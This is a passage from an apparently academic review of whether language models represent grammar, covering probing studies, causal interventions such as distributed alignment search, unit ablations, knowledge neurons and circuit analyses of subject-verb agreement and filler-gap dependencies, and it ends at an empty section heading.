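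The last test compared sentences within each model. If the tree matters to a model's choices, the probe should parse sentences better when the model gets the pair right than when it gets it wrong. For 41 of the 67 paradigms, no model showed a significant difference in this direction. Only eight paradigms had a significant difference in at least five models.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that linear probing "does not at all predict" a model's results on tests of grammar, and that behavioral tests remain the gold standard. The first claim is too strong for the overall regression. The slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with three extra points on BLiMP for every ten points of tree accuracy. The regression covers only 32 models, and many are closely related, including four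 sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. But the finer tests also support the claim, and they aren't limited by the small number of models. Probe scores are therefore not a sound basis for ranking models by grammatical ability.

### A signal for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 look in the hidden states for information about whether a sentence is grammatical, rather than for its syntax tree. They respond to Katzir's claim that language models have no notion of grammaticality apart from likelihood, and to the problem that string probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not compared in pairs.

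Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, without human judgments. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and old books and damaged them by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring ones. "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?". The probe learned to tell the original sentences from the damaged ones using the model's hidden state at the final punctuation mark. The labels are imperfect because deleting a word can leave a good sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged a sample and found about 6% of the damaged sentences acceptable.

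They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or labeled. Real grammatical errors are rarely shuffled words, so a probe that had learned only to spot garbled text should fail on these sentences. The tests included BLiMP, SyntaxGym, CoLA (about 10,700 example sentences from the linguistics literature) and collections in six other languages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. "Pooled" is the chance, in percent, that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. "Pairs" is the usual percentage of correct choices. Guessing gives 50 for both.

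| Test | Measure | String probability | Probe trained on damaged English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | pooled | 60–61 | 76 |
| BLiMP | pairs | 78 | 84–85 |
| CoLA | pooled | 68–70 | 81–82 |
| SyntaxGym | pooled | 51–55 | 61–66 |
| Dutch | pooled | 62 | 65 |
| Dutch | pairs | 84 | 77 |
| Chinese | pooled | 57 | 60 |
| Chinese | pairs | 65 | 69 |
| Russian | pooled | 46 | 58 |

The probe did better than string probability on nearly every test, and the other five models gave similar results in English. The clear exception was the Dutch matched pairs, where string probability did better by two to nine points in all four models tested in other languages. String probability works well on matched pairs because the effect of the message cancels out, and in Dutch that advantage outweighed whatever the probe had learned from English. On the pooled Dutch sentences, where the message doesn't cancel out,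 the probe again did better.

English had exceptions too. On BLiMP's pairs with reflexives and with omitted words, string probability beat the probe in all six models.

The probe's lead on BLiMP pairs is probably also smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its length, which they found worked better than using the total. By this measure, Llama 3.1 chose correctly in 78% of BLiMP's pairs. Warstadt and colleagues had measured 81.5% for GPT-2, a far weaker model, using whole-sentence probabilities. The comparison on pairs therefore seems to understate how well string probability can do. The probe's lead on pooled sentences is more convincing, because correcting for length helps string probability there.

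### Is it only probability in another form?

A model computes its predictions from its hidden states, so a probe might simply be recovering the sentence's probability. Wang and colleagues found that string probability can be estimated fairly well from hidden states. But the grammaticality probe's scores correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", string probability was much better than the probe at picking the more plausible sentence. This is what one would expect if the probe responds mainly to grammar.

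*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, by Jane Li and Najoung Kim, tests the same possibility more directly. They used a simpler probe, the mass-mean probe, on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe uses a direction, θ, which is the average hidden state of the grammatical training sentences minus the average hidden state of the ungrammatical ones. It classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the dot product of θ and the sentence's hidden state is above zero.

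Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ, the difference between the averages, is (4, 2), and a new sentence at (1, −1) gets 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. The probe has nothing to tune, so it has little room to learn the task by itself. Li and Kim compared each probe with others trained on shuffled labels, and counted it as successful only if it beat them significantly and by at least five points.

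They trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP. It succeeded on nine of the 67 paradigms in the smallest model and on 63 in the best one. When they used the probe to choose between the two sentences of a pair, string probability did better in the small models, by up to 13.4 points. The gap shrank as the models got larger, and in some of them the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points.

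The next experiment tested when the signal appears. In "These dogs like/likes to jump", the two versions are identical up to "dogs", and a probe trained on the hidden states there found no signal, as expected. From the verb on, all 25 models had a detectable signal. The signal also carried over from one area of grammar to another, which Li and Kim tested by, for instance, learning a direction from pairs with words like "ever" and applying it to agreement. Excluding cases where training and test sentences came from the same area lowered the share of successful probes by only two to four percentage points, although accuracy was higher within an area than between areas.

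To separate grammaticality from probability, researchers trained probes on misleading samples, with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and would fail on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model and rose in some. The misleading samples made many previously successful probes fail only in the smallest models.

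The signal isn't pure grammar. Probes for grammaticality also worked on about 11% of the datasets that contrast other properties, such as whether an event is plausible or a statement true, compared with about 56% of the datasets on grammar. Li and Kim therefore computed a direction φ for those other properties and removed from θ whatever the two had in common:

θ′ = θ − ((θ·φ) / (φ·φ)) φ

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. The trimmed probe, θ′, detected grammaticality about as well as the original. When φ instead came from probes trained on other grammatical contrasts, detection collapsed. This suggests that the contrasts share a direction that plausibility and truth don't account for.

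### Probing scores as a measure of competence

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) go furthest in trusting probes over outputs. They treat probing as a measure of a model's competence, and prompting and string probability as measures of its performance. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in base and chat versions, on minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. For each set of pairs, they trained a classifier on the hidden states of most of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

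Probing consistently gave the highest scores, followed by string probability and then prompting. On syntax, probing scored 97% and prompting 56.1%. Chat training hardly changed the probing scores but improved the answers to prompts about grammar. Similarly, instruction tuning in Babarytskyi and colleagues' study taught the models to answer without teaching them more Ukrainian. All three methods gave lower scores for pairs that test meaning, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks".

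To allow for what the classifier could achieve by itself, He and colleagues also trained it on random numbers in place of hidden states and adjusted the score:

adjusted score = probe's score × (1 + (0.5 − score on random numbers) / 0.5)

A probe that scores 97% keeps that score if the random version scores 50%. If the random version scores 60%, the probe's score drops to 97% × 0.8, or about 78%.

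This control misses the most likely shortcut, which is to learn a simple cue that the training and test sentences share. Both sets of sentences come from the same datasets, and a program generated BLiMP's sentences from a few templates. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' handwritten rules showed how well simple cues, such as the position of a single word, work on such tests. A classifier trained on a template's sentences can learn such a cue from real hidden states, which reflect the words of the sentence, but not from random numbers, so the adjustment would not lower its score. Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim, both tested their probes on datasets other than those they had trained them on, and got lower scores.

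The comparison is also uneven, because the probe is trained on labeled examples of each contrast and the other two methods use none. He et al. call probing a possible "ground truth" for competence, but we would expect a gap between a trained classifier and an untrained readout even if the model's own predictions used all its knowledge of grammar.

A probe can also appear to reveal hidden knowledge that is mostly available in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested small models on a task other than grammar, judging whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. One model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so it was right half the time. A probe of its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a pooled score of 96%, but the difference between the model's own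 scores for "yes" and "no" already separated them with a score of 89%. The model favored "yes" so strongly that this difference never changed its answer. Shifting the threshold by one fixed amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored less than one point higher than this difference.

The task tests logic, so the numbers don't carry over to grammar. But a fixed preference for one answer could also explain part of the gap that He and colleagues found between probing and prompting. They asked models to answer "1" or "2", and such a preference would pull the score toward 50% if the correct sentence was listed first in half the cases. Some of the knowledge that seems to exist only in the hidden states may also be detectable in the outputs with more careful analysis.

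### How the negative and positive results fit together

Agarwal and colleagues probed for syntax trees, while the two studies from 2026 probed for whether a sentence is grammatical. "The keys to the cabinet rust" and "The keys to the cabinet rusts" have the same tree. To tell them apart, a model also needs to represent that "keys" is plural and combine this with the tree. The structural probe measures neither of these, so accurate trees don't guarantee correct agreement. A grammaticality probe shows that hidden states differ between good and bad sentences, but not how the model arrived at the difference. Li and Kim say that no one has yet established a link between their signal and the model's representation of structure. They suggest checking whether probes for trees fail on the sentences that the grammaticality probe classifies as ungrammatical.

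The studies also make different comparisons. A regression with one point per model can detect only differences between models. Suppose all 32 models encoded the link between subject and verb equally well and relied on it for every sentence. Their BLiMP scores would still differ, perhaps because some had been trained on more text with rare verbs, and the probe score would explain none of the variation. A flat line across models is therefore compatible with every model using its trees. Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim, instead classified sentences within one model at a time. This method can find a clear internal difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in one model, even if the difference is clearer in other models.

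The match rates for single links are harder to explain away because they compare a probe with a model sentence by sentence. The models may not rely on the link, or the link may be present in a form that the linear probe, trained on newspaper text, failed to find in these sentences. Match rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Readable is not the same as used

After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe can probably read from the model's hidden state that "cabinet" is singular. To continue correctly with "are", the model must not base the verb on that number. A hidden state can therefore contain grammatical information that the model should ignore for the task at hand, and a probe will find it just as readily as information the model depends on. The experimenter trains the probe separately, and nothing the probe computes goes back into the model.

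Many kinds of information in a model might also be by-products. When a model reads an ungrammatical word, its prediction has just failed, and the hidden state may keep some trace of the failure. A probe could then detect bad grammar from that trace. Li and Kim's misleading samples don't rule this out, because they controlled the probability of whole sentences, and a fairly probable sentence can still contain one word that is much less expected than its grammatical alternative. The results on plausibility count against it, because "battle" in "The actor won the battle" should also be surprising, yet Wang and colleagues' probe responded to such words less than string probability did. A trace left only by grammatical surprises would be more interesting, but it might still not affect anything the model does next.

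Li and Kim compared the probe with string probability. In some of BLiMP's paradigms the probe did better in nearly all the models, and in others string probability did. They infer that information about grammaticality in the hidden states does not always reach the output. If that is right, behavioral tests can underestimate what a model encodes, and in the paradigms where the probe did better, the model does not fully use a signal that a simple probe can read when it makes its predictions.

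Whether a model uses the information a probe finds matters for calling the probe's score "competence", because Chomsky's competence is knowledge that a speaker draws on in using the language. If only a trained classifier has extracted a property from a network, that property might be knowledge of this kind, or it might play no part in the network's use of language.

Giulianelli and colleagues changed how their LSTM stored the subject's number, and Elazar and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, dependency labels and similar properties from BERT's hidden states. Neither group tested a signal for grammaticality itself. Li and Kim removed the direction for plausibility from their probe but did not change the language model. To find out whether a model uses its grammaticality signal, researchers would have to change the hidden state along that signal's direction and check whether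 the model's predictions change.

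## What do experiments that change a model's internal states add?

In early experiments on LSTMs, Giulianelli and colleagues shifted activations toward the right answer, and Lakretz and colleagues set single units to zero. Many later experiments on transformers use interchange interventions, which replace an activation with the value the model computed while processing another sentence. The rest of the network may never receive a zero there on ordinary text, so an error after zeroing could come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. A copied value is at least one that the model produced itself.

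### One swap, step by step

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, work with pairs of sentence beginnings such as these:

- The author near the senators (the next word should be "is")
- The authors near the senators (the next word should be "are")

Both are grammatical, whereas most behavioral tests pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They share the attractor "senators", so only the subject's number can explain a different verb.

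The experimenter runs the model on "The authors near the senators", called the source, and records the hidden state at one word and one layer. Then the model reads "The author near the senators", called the base. The experimenter stops it at the same word and layer, alters the state, and lets the model finish. Copying the whole state would carry over everything that differs between the two sentences. The experimenter therefore copies only the state's position along one direction:

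h′ = h_b + (h_s·a − h_b·a) a

Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states for the base and the source, and a is the direction, a vector of length 1. The dot product h·a measures how far a state lies along a. The formula replaces the base's value along a with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

In the next table, invented hidden states have only two numbers, and a is (0.6, 0.8).

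| | Hidden state | Position along a |
|---|---|---|
| Base, "The author ..." | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Source, "The authors ..." | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Base after the swap | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

The source lies 3 units lower along a than the base, so the swap adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4) to the base state. If a is the direction in which the model stores the subject's number, the rest of the network should continue "The author near the senators" with "are".

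Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

effect = log [ P(is)/P(are) before the swap × P(are)/P(is) after the swap ]

Suppose "is" has a probability of 20% and "are" 5% before the swap, and "is" has 2% and "are" 16% after it. "Is" goes from 4 times as likely as "are" to one-eighth as likely, so the score is log(4 × 8), or about 3.5 with natural logarithms. A swap that changes nothing scores 0. The score can be positive even when "is" remains more likely. If the swap had only lowered "is" to 10% and left "are" at 5%, the score would be about 0.7.

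The location of the swap also matters. The model predicts the verb directly from the last-layer state at "senators", so some swap there should be able to change the verb. A successful swap at "author" in an early layer is more informative, because the model itself must then carry the changed grammatical number past "near the senators" to the verb.

Several groups had intervened in transformers before this. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues found two mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. The models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. The same year, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues altered how BERT's hidden states mark the boundaries of relative clauses, and BERT's verb predictions changed as expected from English grammar. Karim Lasri and colleagues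 reported in 2022 that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement and encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. In 2023, Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen showed that manipulating the linear encoding of the subject's number in BERT has predictable effects on the verb.

### Searching for the direction

In the example, the direction a was given. In a real model, researchers have to find it, and Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of doing so. They turned 28 of SyntaxGym's test suites into templates and added a new one on gender, for 29 tasks in total. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. For each task, layer and part of the sentence, they used 400 examples to find a direction with each method, then measured the effect of swapping along it on 100 others.

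One method uses the direction along which an ordinary linear probe separates singular from plural subjects. The probe has no information about what the model does next. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does have it. With the model's own weights frozen, DAS adjusts a to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(source's word | base, after the swap)

It looks for the direction that makes the swap work best. The table gives the results for the largest model, with the effect measured at the best part of the sentence and averaged over layers and tasks.

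| How the method finds the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' average states | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering the states into two groups, without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Main axis of variation, without labels | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On the first measure, DAS scores much higher than the probe. If the logarithms are natural, its effect of 9.95 means that the swap multiplied the odds in favor of the source's word by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe.

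The last column comes from a control that Arora and colleagues adapted from the control tasks for probes. They kept the sentences but replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones. In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No model has learned to predict "dog" after a man's name and "give" after a woman's, so a method that can make a model do so is imposing the pattern on it. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the arbitrary one. The probe is more selective than DAS. DAS was more selective only in the three smallest models, which have 70 million parameters or fewer.

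The probe probably avoids the penalty because the new labels don't change how the sentences are grouped. It finds the same direction as before, and moving along that direction has little effect on "dog" and "give". DAS searches again and finds a direction that works for the new words.

### Why a powerful method is weak evidence

The hidden states for "author" and "authors" differ in many small ways, and the later layers will respond somehow to a change in any direction, even one that has nothing to do with number. DAS can therefore often find a direction that happens to raise the probability of the target word. Arora and colleagues measured an effect even in a newly initialized network, as Wu and colleagues had done with a variant of DAS in 2023. Such a network has random weights and has learned no grammar, so the procedure can succeed where there is no mechanism to find. Its success on a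 trained model therefore can't by itself show that the model has one. It shows that the experimenter can make the network produce "are" by changing the state in a certain way, but not that the network normally produces "are" that way.

On the trained models, DAS did better with the real words than with the arbitrary ones, which suggests that not every direction it finds is an artifact. The probe's effect was smaller but is more persuasive, because nobody tuned the probe's direction to change the verb, and swapping along it still changed the model's predictions. The studies of probing accuracy left out this test. It shows that for many of the contrasts in SyntaxGym, the Pythia models use information that a probe can read.

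Interventions can also show which word in a sentence carries a piece of information at each layer of the model, which a behavioral score cannot do. Arora and colleagues traced information about the word "no" through the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used sentence beginnings like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which permits "any" as the next word, and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which doesn't. In the early layers, the information moved to "that". In the middle layers it was at "has", and in the later ones at "landed", where the model needs it to predict "any".

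The makers of Pythia released copies of each model from different points in training, so Arora and colleagues could also see how the route developed. After 1,000 training steps, the information went more or less directly from the first word to the end of the sentence. By step 2,000 it also passed through "has", and by step 3,000 through "that". A filler-gap task showed a similar pattern, but the main verb joined the route only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns such mechanisms in discrete stages. DAS and the probe largely agreed on which words mattered in the finished model, so the route is probably not an artifact of DAS.

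### One direction for several constructions

A direction is better evidence if it also works on sentences that were not used to find it. Filler-gap dependencies are useful for this test because they come in many forms. They occur in questions such as "What did the baker burn?", in relative clauses such as "the bread that the baker burned", and in topicalization, which puts a phrase at the front of the sentence, as in "That bread, the baker burned". Many linguists think that a single mechanism underlies them all. The priming experiments found some evidence that models represent gaps in general, but their measure was open to doubt.

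Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied DAS to the largest of these Pythia models. They found a direction with one construction and then used it for swaps in another. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, summarize the results as showing that seven constructions shared a representation to unequal degrees. Directions from frequent constructions such as questions worked well on others, while rare constructions such as topicalization were mostly targets for directions found elsewhere. Swaps also worked better when the two sentences matched in animacy, meaning both were about living things or both about objects. A fully general rule for gaps would not depend on animacy, so the sharing seems to be partial.

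Desai and Nair asked whether a model that has read about as much as a child has heard develops the same shared representation. They used a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2, trained on the BabyLM challenge's 100 million words, and copies saved during training. After "Who did the teacher like", the sentence should end, but without the filler "who", the same words need an object such as "him". They used DAS to look for a direction in the model's internal states that turned one expectation into the other. The table gives the largest effect in any layer once the model had seen 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

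| Direction found with | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Each direction worked best on its own construction but also worked on the other one. Desai and Nair had expected the frequent construction to help the rare one, as it had in the larger model, but they found the opposite. The difference disappeared when the model received more text.

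The effect was about 0.8 at one million tokens and about 3 at ten million, and it passed 8 only after about 50 million. Ten million tokens is supposed to match the input of a child between two and five, and children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that predicting words is not enough to learn the right generalizations from the amount of language a child receives, and that a learner needs built-in biases specific to language.

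The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Desai and Nair call values above 8 strong and values from 3 to 6 moderate by comparison with CausalGym's averages for Pythia. But they report the maximum over layers, while CausalGym reports the average, so the same mechanism would score higher on their scale. Nobody knows which value on either scale would correspond to what an 18-month-old can do. Their four experiments also lack a control with arbitrary words, which makes the upward trend harder to interpret. In CausalGym, the raw effect of DAS rose from 3.94 in the smallest model to 9.95 in the largest, while its selectivity rose only from 1.84 to 2.48. Much of the growth in the raw effect came from larger models being easier to influence in general, and a model could also become easier to influence as it learns. The transfer between constructions is harder to dismiss, although Desai and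 Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have contributed to it.

### From one language to another

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied directions found in one language to another. For example, they might find a direction using "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then use it to change "è" to "sono" in the Italian version. They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters in 15 languages, though not every construction in every language. The constructions included agreement, the gender of pronouns ("James lied because he") and gaps in embedded questions.

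In all four models, directions worked across languages significantly better than in the controls. They had little effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", or on the other two constructions. This control is easier to pass than the one in CausalGym. Boguraev and colleagues tested a finished direction on arbitrary words to check whether it was specific. Arora and colleagues instead used DAS to fit a new direction to such words, which tests how much DAS can impose. But DAS fitted the English direction without any Italian sentences, and it's hard to see how an arbitrary trick for English would also pick the right Italian verb.

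Another possibility is that the directions only link words that translate each other, such as "is" and "è". The experimenters used a control modeled on one in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, keeping the sentences but changing the grammatical words that could follow. Directions for agreement and gaps still worked. Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar syntax, at every position and for all three constructions. Both results count against this possibility. The amount of training text in a language seemed to matter little, but that comparison involved one model and only 7 to 13 languages. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share related words and pieces of words, and there were too few data to separate these influences.

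Boguraev and colleagues note limits on what DAS can reveal. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for two things. A direction found in English might therefore work less well in Arabic, but the experiment would show only the weaker effect. It would not show that the model has a third category or how it handles one.

### Switching off one percent of the units

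Interchange experiments look for a direction that may be spread over every unit in a layer. Neuroscientists use a different approach to find the part of the brain that responds to faces. They compare brain activity for faces with activity for other objects. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied this approach to all 67 BLiMP paradigms in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

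For each paradigm, they recorded every unit's activation at the end of 500 grammatical sentences and their 500 ungrammatical partners. They then set to zero the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between the two groups, and tested the model on the paradigm's other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they set a random 1% to zero.

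Losses varied widely around this average. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five models lost 3.9 on average. DeepSeek's model lost 0.76 points, less than the average loss from removing random units. The ablations therefore show a clear causal role for the selected units in two models, a modest one in four, and hardly any in one. A small loss could mean that the model doesn't depend on those units, or that it spreads the same information so widely that removing 1% of the units leaves enough of it.

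Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly studied whether different rules use the same units. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 paradigms, which is evidence against a general "syntax area". Agreement was the main exception. Paradigms that test agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this student", "these students") shared 69% of their units on average. The figure was 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. Paradigms testing different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement paradigms shared only 6% to 8% with paradigms that don't involve agreement. This partly addresses whether a model has one rule or many narrow ones, since a model with a separate trick for every construction would not be expected to reuse units.

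One of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' own controls weakens their claim, however. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar, and looked for the units that responded. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is about twice the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, and only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because different kinds of agreement overlap more than this, but some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general.

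They also describe their analysis of overlap as mostly correlational. Switching off the units for one paradigm lowered accuracy on that paradigm, but they have not yet shown that the units shared by two kinds of agreement are the ones that matter for both.

The results across languages resemble those from DAS. In a comparison of 57 languages, Gemma's units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar syntax. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of these units, the most of any pair in the benchmark, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Because the two methods select very different things, their similar results are better evidence together than either is alone. The results differ on gaps. DAS found a structure common to several constructions with gaps, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not find overlap comparable to what they found for agreement. They acknowledge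 that their procedure could easily miss a direction spread thinly over many units.

### Two neurons for "these" and "those"

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a transformer stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in a few "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward parts of its layers, outside the attention mechanism. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested this idea on grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). In a minimal pair, the correct form has only one wrong alternative, while a fact has many, since any other city could replace Ottawa.

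Niu and colleagues applied Dai's search method to BERT, using BLiMP pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They found two neurons, one that mattered for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero before a plural noun made plural words less probable and most singular ones more probable. The effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Judged by these changes in probability, the researchers had localized grammatical number as well as anyone had localized facts.

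But BERT still chose correctly in 94.8% of the pairs, down from 100%, and its accuracy fell by less in the related paradigms. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of word use rather than linguistic or factual knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

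The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that two neurons are not the whole mechanism, but it may understate their role because the determiner stands right next to its noun in these sentences. The importance of the two number units in Gulordava's LSTM was apparent only when an attractor separated the subject from its verb. The effect on "scattered" is a weaker argument. A model that represents a noun as plural should predict "scattered" before it more often, because people write it more often before plurals. A neuron that carries number would therefore affect both words that must agree and words that merely tend to go with plurals. The result does show that the neuron isn't a rule of agreement, since a rule would apply only to words that must agree.

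Niu and colleagues also tried ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing a model's weights. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit changed what follows "the authors", not how verbs agree with subjects in general. This is partly by design, because editing a model's answer about the capital of Canada is supposed to leave its answer about the capital of France unchanged. Still, successfully editing one sentence is poor evidence that the editor has found the rule behind it.

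### Circuits for agreement

Niu and colleagues recommend studying the whole chain of components that leads to a decision. Researchers who study circuits try to do this, and subject-verb agreement is one of their standard tasks. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) and Michael Lepori and colleagues (2023) each isolated a small subnetwork that supports agreement. Marks and colleagues built theirs, a "sparse feature circuit", from features instead of units. A separate network rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned inventory. The hope is that each feature will have a single, recognizable meaning, such as "plural subject".

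Boguraev and colleagues decided against using such features because other researchers have found seemingly interpretable ones in untrained networks, and because the set of features found changes from one training run to the next. The first objection applies just as well to DAS, the method they chose instead.

The components in a circuit depend partly on how the experimenter finds it. The usual method runs the model on one sentence, replaces each component's activations in turn with those from a contrasting sentence, and keeps the components whose replacement changes the answer. For "The key to the cabinets", the contrast could be "The keys to the cabinets", which changes only the subject's number, or a sentence about dogs, which also changes the noun. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such choices changed the resulting circuit, sometimes unpredictably,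 and in which a circuit found with one template failed on paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative doesn't need contrasting sentences. It looks for patterns in the model's gradients that stay constant across paraphrases. Gradients measure how the model's error would respond to small changes in its weights. They tested the method in the smallest version of GPT-2 on twelve tasks, three of which were forms of subject-verb agreement. The method grouped those three together and assigned them five components. These components helped with all three tasks, but also with two tasks about gendered pronouns, so "subject-verb agreement" is too narrow a label for what they do. This overlap fits Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that verb and pronoun agreement share units.

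*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of circuits for different parts of grammar. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in five models for ten tasks, some about linguistic form and others about uses of language such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for the other tasks, and just as little with each other. But circuits for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than circuits for non-formal tasks did. Circuits with few parts in common can therefore partly perform each other's tasks, so a low count of shared units, like the one between most of BLiMP's paradigms, doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

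## Which claims can behavior settle, and which need internal evidence?

"This model knows subject-verb agreement" can mean at least five things, and evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another. Much of the disagreement over language models arises because people defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

| Claim | Grammatical example | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
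| The model usually inflects correctly | It writes "the keys to the cabinet are" in ordinary text | Outputs on a fair sample of that text |
| A rule is learnable from text | A network learns which auxiliary to move in a question | Outputs, if the experimenters know the training text |
| The model follows one rule and not another | It agrees with the subject, not with the first noun | Outputs if the rules disagree on some sentence, otherwise internal evidence |
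| The model works as people do | Plural attractors mislead it more than singular ones | Outputs can refute it, but support requires evidence about the process in both |
| The behavior will hold on unseen inputs | It agrees across a type of clause that nobody tested | Outputs for more sentences of the same kind. For new kinds, internal evidence helps but guarantees nothing |

### How often the verb is right

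Suppose a publisher wants to know how often a model gets verbs wrong in news reports. The publisher can have the model write 1,000 sentences and count the errors. If there are 10, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. An estimate based on hidden states would be no better and probably worse, since Agarwal and colleagues found that probe scores hardly predict scores on grammar tests. The sample has to match the intended use. Attractors are rare in ordinary text, so this error rate would be too low for legal prose full of long subjects.

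### Learning a rule from text

Some predictions about learning concern only what a system can do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall a 2015 claim by Everaert and colleagues that statistical approaches could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structures. A model with no such structures built in that reliably preferred the first type of sentence would refute this claim, regardless of how it did so.

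To show that a network learned a particular rule, experimenters must also know what its training text contained. The small networks that McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained in 2018 tended to form questions by moving the first auxiliary. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald's reply to commentaries on their article, cites a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues that used the same training data with a more realistic training objective. These models learned the rule based on structure, which shows that it can be learned from those sentences. The 2018 result therefore showed only what the earlier networks learned under their kind of training. The experimenters could establish this without looking inside the models because they controlled the training data.

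Critics reply that such successes are uninformative because neural networks can approximate anything. Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to the problem with epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to predict planetary motion. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't explain why planets move as they do. The objection is sound against a claim that a model explains why languages have the rules they have, but much weaker against a claim about learning. A network that could represent any pattern still has to learn this one from a limited amount of text, and the networks of 2018 did not.

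### One rule or another

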